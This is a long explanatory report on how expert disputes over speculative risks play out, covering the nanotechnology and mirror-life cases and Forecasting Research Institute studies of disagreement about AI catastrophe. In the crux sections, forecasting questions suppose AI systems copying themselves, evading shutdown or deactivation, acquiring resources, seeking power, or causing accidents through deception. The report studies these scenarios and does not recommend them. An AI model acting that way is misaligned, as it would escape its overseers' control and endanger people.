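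In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The audience voted 67% to 33% in favour before the debate and 64% to 36% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because the vote moved towards them, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

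An hour or two of argument between prominent experts produced no large net shift in the audience's vote, but the vote doesn't show how many people changed their minds. A net shift of three points could mean that 3% of the audience switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and nobody else moved, or that 20% switched to their side and 17% switched away from it.

The result is also weak evidence that the winners argued better. Bengio and Tegmark began with about twice as many supporters, so they had more to lose. If the teams were equally persuasive and each won over 9% of the people who had disagreed with it, LeCun and Mitchell would gain 6 points and lose 3, which is the net gain of 3 points that the Munk Debates announced.

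People who voted only once could have produced the same figures. If nobody changed their mind, but one in eight of the motion's original supporters didn't vote again, support would still have dropped from 67% to 64%. Audience members who know the rules can also help the side they favour by voting for the other side at the start.

Even if everyone had voted honestly, the vote would have been a poor measure of belief in the danger, because a listener whose estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 50% to 5% during the debate might have voted the same way both times. The audience also heard only one version of the debate, so nobody can say how much the speakers' tone contributed to the result.

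Organisers could learn much more by asking each listener for a probability before the debate, after it and a month later, and by asking the same questions of people who wanted tickets but did not get them. They could also ask the speakers, since the Munk vote recorded only the audience's opinion. None of the four experts on stage changed sides.

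## Earlier disputes over speculative technology: molecular nanotechnology and mirror life

The experts at the Munk debate had one evening to change one another's minds. Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued about molecular nanotechnology for much longer, from 2001 to 2003, increasingly in public, but never agreed. In discussions of mirror life, by contrast, several scientists came to oppose a project they had hoped to carry out themselves.

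### Could a machine build things molecule by molecule?

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Drexler described *molecular assemblers*, imagined devices that would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into precise positions. He expected enormous benefits but warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten all life on Earth. Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, read the book in 1991 and later said it had started his work in nanotechnology. By 2001 he was a leading advocate of public funding for the field, and he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible.

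Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the available space, and the atoms they picked up would stick to them. Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would hold whole molecules and bring them together at the right angle, as enzymes do in living cells.

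*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented this letter and three more in *Chemical & Engineering News*. In the second letter, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work only in water and so could never make steel or a silicon crystal. He asked what other chemistry Drexler had in mind.

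Drexler answered that his factories would use computers, conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes, and that holding molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions. He cited his 1992 book *Nanosystems* for the supporting calculations. In the last letter, Smalley agreed that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but said it would usually be the wrong reaction. He expected very few reactions to work reliably this way.

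The length of that list was probably the central question. Chemists could have investigated it one reaction at a time, whereas they could hardly have tested whether assemblers in general were impossible. But Smalley raised it in the last letter of the exchange.

### How the exchange turned personal

In an open letter, Drexler accused Smalley of misrepresenting his work and sarcastically thanked him for attacks so weak that readers might think nobody had a valid criticism. Smalley replied by apologising for any offence, praising Drexler's book and asking a series of questions, including one about enzymes. Drexler's next letter was also polite, but he responded to the enzyme question by writing about factories instead.

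Smalley's last letter was the most hostile of the four. He told Drexler that he lived in "a pretend world" and that "you and people around you have scared our children." Smalley had recently read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. He said he didn't expect Drexler to stop, and he asked other chemists to help him reassure children, so by then he was mainly addressing the onlookers.

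Drexler had been addressing other people as well. Both of his letters called for an independent scientific review, and the second warned that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. Smalley feared that talk of danger would make nanotechnology lose public support. Both men therefore had reasons to win the argument in public that were unrelated to changing the other's mind.

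Neither Drexler nor Smalley conceded much. They agreed that fingers could not pick up and place single atoms, but Drexler had never claimed they could. Smalley conceded a point about enzymes, but on the condition that they need water. Drexler's description of the technology had changed since 1986, and he now said that his factories involved no swarms of roaming nanobots. Smalley still attacked the nanobots in his final letter, although Drexler did still expect factories to build more factories.

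### What others made of it

Drexler's supporters thought he had won. The Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded, announced that Smalley had failed to defend national policy. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, the inventor Kurzweil (2003) also sided with Drexler and predicted that molecular assembly would be helping overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. The blog post *Clash of the Nanotech Titans* (2003) was more detached and described the debate as a contest over pride and reputation as well as science.

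Smalley's argument that controlled synthesis requires water has not held up. Chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents, and chemists make many compounds without water. In a 2004 letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion, but of none willing to defend the claim about water. That was a fair point against one argument, but it did not show that assemblers would work.

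In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council examined the question and supported neither man. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems would carry out, how fast they would run or how often they would make errors, and it recommended experiments. Chemists have since built simple molecular machines, including one from David Leigh's group in 2013 that joins amino acids in a set order. It works in solution and resembles a cell's protein-making machinery more than the kind of factory Drexler described, which nobody has built.

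In 2011 the management scholar Sarah Kaplan and the historian Joanna Radin argued that the magazine had helped create the conflict. It attracted readers by reducing complicated uncertainties to two opposing views, while Drexler and Smalley used its pages to argue over what counted as nanotechnology. On this account, the format discouraged both men from conceding points.

A later exchange about the same technology was more productive. The physicist Philip Moriarty, a sceptic, corresponded with Chris Phoenix, who supported Drexler's ideas, about whether particular reactions would work. Moriarty later obtained public funding for experiments on building structures mechanically, atom by atom, though he still doubted the larger vision. The two men argued more calmly than Drexler and Smalley, but also in more detail, and Moriarty, unlike Smalley, had not spent years telling the public that assemblers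 were impossible.

### Balanced information divided the public

Most lay people had no opinion about nanotechnology to defend. In 2009 Dan Kahan and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about the subject. Some received only a minimal description, while others also read a short, balanced account of nanotechnology's possible benefits and risks. Everyone then said whether they thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

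The researchers compared people who favoured individual freedom and established authority with people who favoured equality and collective responsibility. Without the extra information, the two groups hardly differed. Among those who read it, the first group mostly saw benefits and the second was much more worried about risks.

Nobody insulted these readers or told them which side their political allies were on. They may have used their existing views about industry and technology to decide which half of the account to believe, which could be reasonable if those views were well founded. Each condition had different participants, so the experiment doesn't show how much any individual's views changed. But it does suggest that presenting both sides politely may not lead an audience to agree, and that Drexler and Smalley's onlookers could have divided even if both men had stayed calm.

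### How scientists came to oppose mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms of all these molecules.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but some scientists wanted to. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a 2019 meeting in Virginia where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists discussed ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. The foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group hoping to create mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Chemists had mentioned the danger in 1992, but the meeting included no immunologist. John Glass,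 a synthetic biologist who attended, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, was more worried. He had begun studying the risks with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks among other causes. Over dinner in February 2022, he explained his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, and hoped Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't find one, so he took the problem to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew, hoping they could.

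From late 2023, the private conversations grew into an organised attempt by specialists to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would pose an existential threat. One of them was Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 grant. She became convinced that the danger was real and was embarrassed not to have noticed it first.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist, initially wasn't worried about mirror life because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering an earlier stage of infection. Before the body makes many antibodies, other immune cells must detect the invader using receptors that fit the molecules of normal bacteria. Mirror molecules would fit these receptors badly, like a left hand in a right-handed glove.

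James Smith, who helped coordinate the group, first wondered what mirror bacteria would eat. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that they could grow in blood because it contains enough nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, such as glycerol. He also pointed to people with inherited immune disorders, who can die in childhood even though only one part of their immune system has failed. Smith was especially impressed that leading scientists had looked for a flaw in the argument and found none.

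The scientists' failure to find a hole in the argument is good evidence only if they would probably have found one had it existed. They could check the parts of the argument in their own fields, but nobody could test a living mirror bacterium. It is also unclear how many specialists heard the argument and remained unconvinced, since the people who sign a warning are those who agree with it.

### From private talks to a public warning

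The group published its warning in *Science* in December 2024, almost three years after Esvelt and Relman's dinner. Before publication, members briefed officials at the White House and the National Security Agency, as well as research funders. Glass says they were trying not to take anyone by surprise.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The bacteria might also spread through soil and water with few natural enemies, because the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. The 38 authors wrote that most of them were sceptical at first. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and invited contrary evidence.

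The article still concludes bluntly that unless strong evidence of safety appears, nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, and funders should refuse to pay for attempts. It does not call for new limits on most research into mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. A longer technical report published alongside it explains why the group went public. They thought that if they stayed silent, well-meaning scientists would probably build mirror bacteria eventually, whereas a warning would give little practical help to anyone malicious while the technical barriers remained so high.

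### What the critics answered

Critics have questioned both the danger of mirror life and the urgency of addressing it. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, molecular biologist Andrew Ellington said that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones. Other scientists note that sugars called glycans already occur in left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. Slides from a National Academies event say that the probability of a catastrophe is "likely much lower" than others had argued, and that a moratorium would need much more research first.

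In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), one expert does not take the threat seriously at all because nobody has come close to making a mirror organism. This objection is weaker because Adamala and colleagues also thought mirror life was at least a decade away, and they wanted to stop the work before anyone could make a mirror organism.

Researchers could settle part of the dispute without making a living organism. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland that the next step should be to test whether the immune system detects mirror molecules. Computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence about immunity is less certain. Esvelt thinks the work should stop in any case, because no economic benefit could justify risking humanity's whole future. Someone who accepts that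 reasoning can support a ban even if they think catastrophe is fairly unlikely.

In response to the warning, several funders have said they won't support work aimed at creating mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. No such moratorium was in place in February 2026, though the scientists behind the warning knew of nobody trying to make mirror bacteria. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) still said that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in ten to thirty years.

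Scientists now disagree most about *mirror ribosomes*, the machines that would make mirror proteins inside a cell. Adamala wants research to stop before anyone builds one, because she thinks a mirror cell could follow fairly easily. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, thinks that mirror ribosomes could help produce medicines and that a living mirror organism is still far beyond present science. Some researchers want to do the disputed work now, and private discussion has not ended the disagreement.

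### Comparing the two cases

| | Molecular nanotechnology | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|
| Who was being persuaded | Smalley, then chemists and policymakers | Specialists in several fields, then funders and governments |
| Tone | Accusing, briefly courteous, then contemptuous | Mostly an invitation to find mistakes |
| Audience | Readers of a chemistry magazine | Colleagues in private for almost three years, then the public |
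| Result | Neither man changed his position on assemblers | Several former supporters came to oppose mirror life, but others remain unconvinced |

Tone and privacy may explain the difference. Smalley would have had to retract a public claim in front of his profession, while Hand could drop his first objection without many people knowing he had made it. The mirror life group also asked people to attack the argument, which gave sceptics something useful to do besides defend themselves.

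But the mirror life scientists had a stronger case. They could offer immunologists and ecologists new combinations of facts that these specialists could partly check for themselves. Drexler was repeating a case he had made for years, and it relied on calculations about machines nobody knew how to build. Smalley might have rejected it just as firmly in a friendly conversation over dinner, and Hand might have accepted the argument about immune receptors even from someone who had insulted him.

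Smalley and Glass also stood to lose different things by agreeing. Smalley was protecting his reputation and the funding of a field he had promoted. Glass found it distressing to think that his life's work could contribute to a catastrophe, but he could oppose mirror bacteria and keep making ordinary synthetic cells. An AI researcher who becomes convinced that advanced AI is too dangerous to build may have to give up a job, and so may be in a position more like Smalley's.

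Tone, strength of evidence and career stakes all favoured persuasion in the mirror life case, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The two cases are also well known partly because of how they ended. Other scientists may have raised an alarm just as tactfully in private and persuaded nobody, but such conversations seldom leave a record.

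## Structured attempts to make experts on AI risk persuade each other

Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has paid people who disagree about AI catastrophe to argue with one another, and recorded their estimates of the risk as they did so. The arguments lasted weeks or months and were mostly courteous, but hardly anyone moved far towards the other side.

### The 2022 tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and nobody is sure which early events are informative. The tournament they helped design therefore rewarded people for explaining their forecasts persuasively as well as for being right.

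The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, biological threats, climate change and nuclear war. Hadshar's summary of the AI results swaps these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

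Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, the organisers combined these into mixed teams, whose members tried to persuade one another and wrote up the main arguments. Finally, each team read another team's arguments, and everyone could revise their forecasts again.

The organisers could check forecasts about the next few years against events. For later dates they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. This gives people a reason to understand the other side, but it doesn't reward a forecaster who alone is right about extinction unless others come to agree. The organisers also gave prizes for good explanations.

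The table shows the final median estimates. "Catastrophe" means AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

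After months of discussion, the experts still thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that participants exchanged millions of words but their views barely converged, and that they disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025), concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

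Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when the answer could never embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This is weak evidence, since anyone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2050s would do the same. They also found that these participants overestimated how worried other people were. This is stronger evidence, because it suggests that they misjudged how convincing others found their case.

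Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain little of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI would either be able to replace all human labour cheaply or have transformed the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and six times afterwards.

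The two groups agreed much more about what to do. Hadshar reports that both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different disasters. Persuading a superforecaster to support AI safety research may therefore not require changing their estimate of the risk.

### Eight weeks of arguing in pairs

Critics thought the tournament hadn't given persuasion a fair chance. Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant, Damien Laird, recalled that team discussion dwindled as the tournament went on.

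The institute responded with an adversarial collaboration, a method psychologists had developed for scientific disputes. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues define it as a process in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. Nobody can run a decisive test of whether AI will cause human extinction, so the forecasters instead looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds.

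Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project, which ran in April and May 2023, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited eleven people they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. This concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of them.

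The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might transform this century, along with other material on the danger, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Members of the two groups argued on a private forum and paired up for a video call every two weeks. On these calls, each person had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in the few times a discussion became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

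| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

As a group, the sceptics hardly moved towards the concerned participants' view, since their median estimate rose slightly but their mean fell. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but at most three of the six could have been responding to the sceptics' arguments. The other three said they had changed their estimates because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out that spring, so the news may have changed more minds than the participants did.

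Afterwards, both groups could describe most of each other's arguments accurately. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics remembered particular arguments, such as the claim that AI systems with many different goals might all seek power, but were less aware that their opponents started from the assumption that things would go wrong.

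Seven of the eleven sceptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the sceptics. Three concerned participants and one sceptic were dissatisfied. As in the experiments on receptive wording, people can think well of an opponent without changing their own opinion.

The 2023 project is the evidence on respectful persuasion that most resembles the case of the researcher and the colleague. It suggests that courtesy alone won't do much to change an estimate that someone has already thought hard about, but it can't show whether contempt would have done any harm.

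### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers of the 2023 project came up with about 250 possible cruxes. To compare the best of them, Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much each answer would be expected to reduce a person's uncertainty. If *p* is the person's probability of catastrophe, then:

uncertainty = −*p*·log(*p*) − (1 − *p*)·log(1 − *p*)

The value of a crux is how much a person expects their uncertainty to fall, on average, once they know the answer. Uncertainty is zero for someone who is sure either way and highest for someone at 50%.

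In one of the project's examples, Alice sees a 20% chance of existential catastrophe. She also sees a 35% chance that an AI system will soon show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If one does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if none does, it will fall to 15.7%. With natural logarithms, her uncertainty is 0.500 now and would be 0.593 after a yes or 0.435 after a no. The average, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, is:

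0.35 × 0.593 + 0.65 × 0.435 = 0.490

The question would therefore reduce her uncertainty by about 0.010, or 2%. That would still have ranked it among the concerned group's best questions. Counting only each participant's own best question, the median reduction was about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics. By the same measure, the test the colleague agreed to earlier, whether a deceptive AI system causes a serious accident by 2030, would remove about 8%.

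A crux can reduce each person's uncertainty and still leave two people as far apart as before, so the project also measured how much closer each crux would bring each sceptic to each concerned participant. The strongest question on this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The table shows the answers of two participants whom the report calls Blake and Yael.

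| | Chance of a yes | Risk estimate now | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them, in points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two chances of a yes into one figure of about 22%. Weighting the outcomes by that figure gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, only one point less than now. On the project's logarithmic scale, which also takes account of ratios, the disagreement shrinks by about 5%.

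If the answer were yes, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. They can expect to end up closer only because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake to a yes, and the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But the median sceptic put the chance of a yes at 1%, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant.

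By the rule on expected changes of mind, people with very low estimates of the risk can't consistently think a crux is likely to raise their estimates much. Even an event that would shock the sceptics would leave them far below the concerned group. For example, if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1.3%.

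### Questions that left people further apart

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, those people were five well-known AI safety researchers. If at least three of them halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same. One sceptic, whom the report calls Gus, said that those researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and that any update would depend on their reasons. Sceptics would learn most from superforecasters changing their minds.

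This behaviour is what the formula for a partly reliable speaker predicts when people trust their own side's judgement and doubt the other side's. It also helps explain why weeks of discussion achieved so little. The researcher may do better to find out whose change of mind would impress the colleague, and persuade that person first.

Some popular topics were poor cruxes. The median participant in both groups wouldn't change their estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required companies to test AI systems before release. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and the danger, and didn't find 4% very surprising.

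Much faster growth did seem relevant, but participants disagreed about whether it would be a good or bad sign. Asked about a year of global growth above 15% before 2070, ten people said it would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Two experts who came to agree that AI will transform the economy could therefore end up disagreeing more about the danger.

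### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups came closest to agreeing when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being. The table shows the median probabilities that at least one would happen in each period.

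| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the chance of disaster over a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The concerned group expected any disaster to come within a lifetime, while the sceptics spread the risk over centuries.

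Both the sceptics and the concerned participants thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics argued that the last few tasks might take very long to automate, as with self-driving cars, and that machines would need physical as well as mental abilities to take over. Their estimate of the chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely was also five times the concerned group's.

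The groups agreed partly because the question covered falling well-being as well as extinction. Falling well-being is easier to imagine, so including it brought the groups closer even for the period before 2100. They remained very far apart on whether AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, with the median concerned participant putting the chance at 12% and the median sceptic at 0.02%.

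If the colleague agrees that AI may well end badly within a few centuries, the researcher no longer has to show that the danger is real. The two can instead discuss how quickly it might arrive and whether people would notice in time. Some evidence about speed comes in every year.

### What happened to the early forecasts

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities both groups gave in 2022 to what later happened.

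| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. The odds would be about 65 to one if the results were independent, but they are much lower because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. It is still reasonable to trust the experts more than the superforecasters about the speed of AI progress.

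This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and how likely they thought the various long-run catastrophes were.

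Superforecasters who accept that they were wrong about the speed of AI might still raise their estimates of extinction risk only modestly. When they assumed that highly capable AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate rose to 1%. If they answered honestly, even completely changing their minds about timelines would leave them well below the AI experts' 3%.

The tournament stopped collecting forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the launch of ChatGPT, so its data can't show whether participants have changed their minds since. The 2023 sceptics had all taken part in the tournament, and their median estimate was still only 0.10% in April 2023, just after GPT-4 came out. But the organisers had chosen them for their low estimates, so other superforecasters may have changed their estimates more.

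One proposed crux was whether, in 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster will put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or more. In 2023, the median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 30%.

### Why so few people moved

Low engagement was a plausible explanation of the tournament result, but it does not explain the 2023 project's result well. The sceptics read the other side's essays, questioned its specialists and spent about 80 hours on the subject, yet their estimates hardly changed. The concerned group did less work and had no comparable reading list of sceptical arguments, but its estimates fell more. Eight weeks may still be too short to understand an unfamiliar way of thinking, even if people can summarise it by then.

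Selection probably explains part of the result. The organisers wanted people who disagreed strongly, so superforecasters whom the tournament had persuaded to forecast above 1% couldn't join the sceptics in 2023. That left sceptics whom months of argument had already failed to persuade. The concerned participants included people who work on AI safety, and the organisers looked for people who could explain the case for concern well. Machine learning researchers who have never thought much about extinction could be easier to persuade in either direction.

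Participants may also have already known many of the arguments. The concerned group knew the case for danger well, and the sceptics had spent part of the previous year discussing it. Rosenberg and colleagues note that discussion alone gave participants little new evidence about AI, so a small change in their views may have been reasonable. But that can't explain why the two groups disagreed so much in the first place, since both had heard the same arguments.

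The best explanation for that is a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents, and thought humanity would survive only if many things went right.

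Suppose, for example, that five independent steps each have a 50% chance of going wrong. The probability of catastrophe is about 3% if catastrophe requires all five to go wrong, but about 97% if survival requires all five to go right. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of every step and still disagree almost completely about the risk, because they disagree about what happens by default.

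The groups also differed over what counts as evidence. The concerned participants would rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous. This was the main sign of a deep disagreement in the earlier list of questions. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, and the concerned participants thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

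Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement questioned how general this difference is. One suggested that the concerned group has to rely on theory because human extinction has no precedent. Anyone who predicts it has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while a sceptic can point to the past. The same people might be wary of long theoretical arguments about other subjects.

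Another reader thought the result should worry the concerned group, because an argument is probably weak if people with a good record of predicting events study it for weeks and remain unmoved. The reader also thought AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, since if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. This is a fair reason for some doubt, but the superforecasters' record comes mostly from questions about politics and economics over a year or two, and they did worse than the experts at predicting AI progress. The superforecasters may also be attached to the methods that made their reputations.

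### Adversarial collaborations in science

Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations seem to change their minds more often than the AI forecasters did. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects, asking whether the work had led them or their opponent to shift beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% gave complicated answers. Few had abandoned their original theory, but many had found that each side's idea held under different conditions.

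The scholars reported only minor personal conflicts. They said these projects took more work at the start than ordinary ones but produced high-quality results and a more thoughtful debate after publication. But *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* covers only people who finished a project, and those who fell out with their opponents partway through might have described the method differently. The scholars also reported their own changes of mind, whereas the AI forecasters gave numerical forecasts before and after.

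The scientists had two advantages unrelated to manners. They could run an experiment together and get evidence new to both sides, while the forecasters could mostly just exchange arguments. The scientists could also both turn out to be partly right, because an effect in psychology can appear in one setting and not in another, whereas the forecasters' question of whether humanity survives to 2100 has only two possible outcomes.

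*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports an experiment from INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration between supporters of different theories of consciousness. It notes that researchers who need a test on which every theory makes a prediction may have to settle for one that is peripheral to some of the theories. A side that loses such a test can reasonably keep its theory. The AI forecasters' cruxes had a similar weakness, because the questions had to resolve by 2030 and most of the disagreement was about what would happen later.

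### Looking for common ground instead

In November 2025, experts from two other groups with opposing views wrote a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, setting out what they agreed on. In April of that year, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did.

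The authors agreed on more than readers of the two earlier works might have expected. They agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI systems with human intentions. They also agreed that people should not hand critical decisions to AI, and that governments need to understand what AI companies are doing and watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research. Both sides thought that if AI with human-level abilities in every area did arrive in the next few years, it would not be a normal technology, but they still disagreed about how likely it was to arrive that soon.

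Nobody recorded the authors' beliefs beforehand, and they may have agreed on most of these points all along, so the essay isn't evidence of persuasion. But it shows that experts with very different forecasts can support some of the same policies, as the superforecasters and AI experts did when they divided up money for preventing disasters. One of the 2023 sceptics thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. If the colleague thinks the same of a 5% chance, the researcher could ask what they should do about the risk instead of disputing the number.

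## What interviews, reading and public talks did to views of AI risk

The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project had already spent months on AI risk when they met the concerned group. Most AI researchers have never studied the subject in that much depth, so a first serious conversation might affect them more. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, had 97 conversations with AI researchers, many of whom were new to the arguments about AI risk.

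### Ninety-seven conversations

The interviews took place in February and early March 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT launched, so they show how researchers responded when advanced AI seemed more remote than it does now. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of the interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations.

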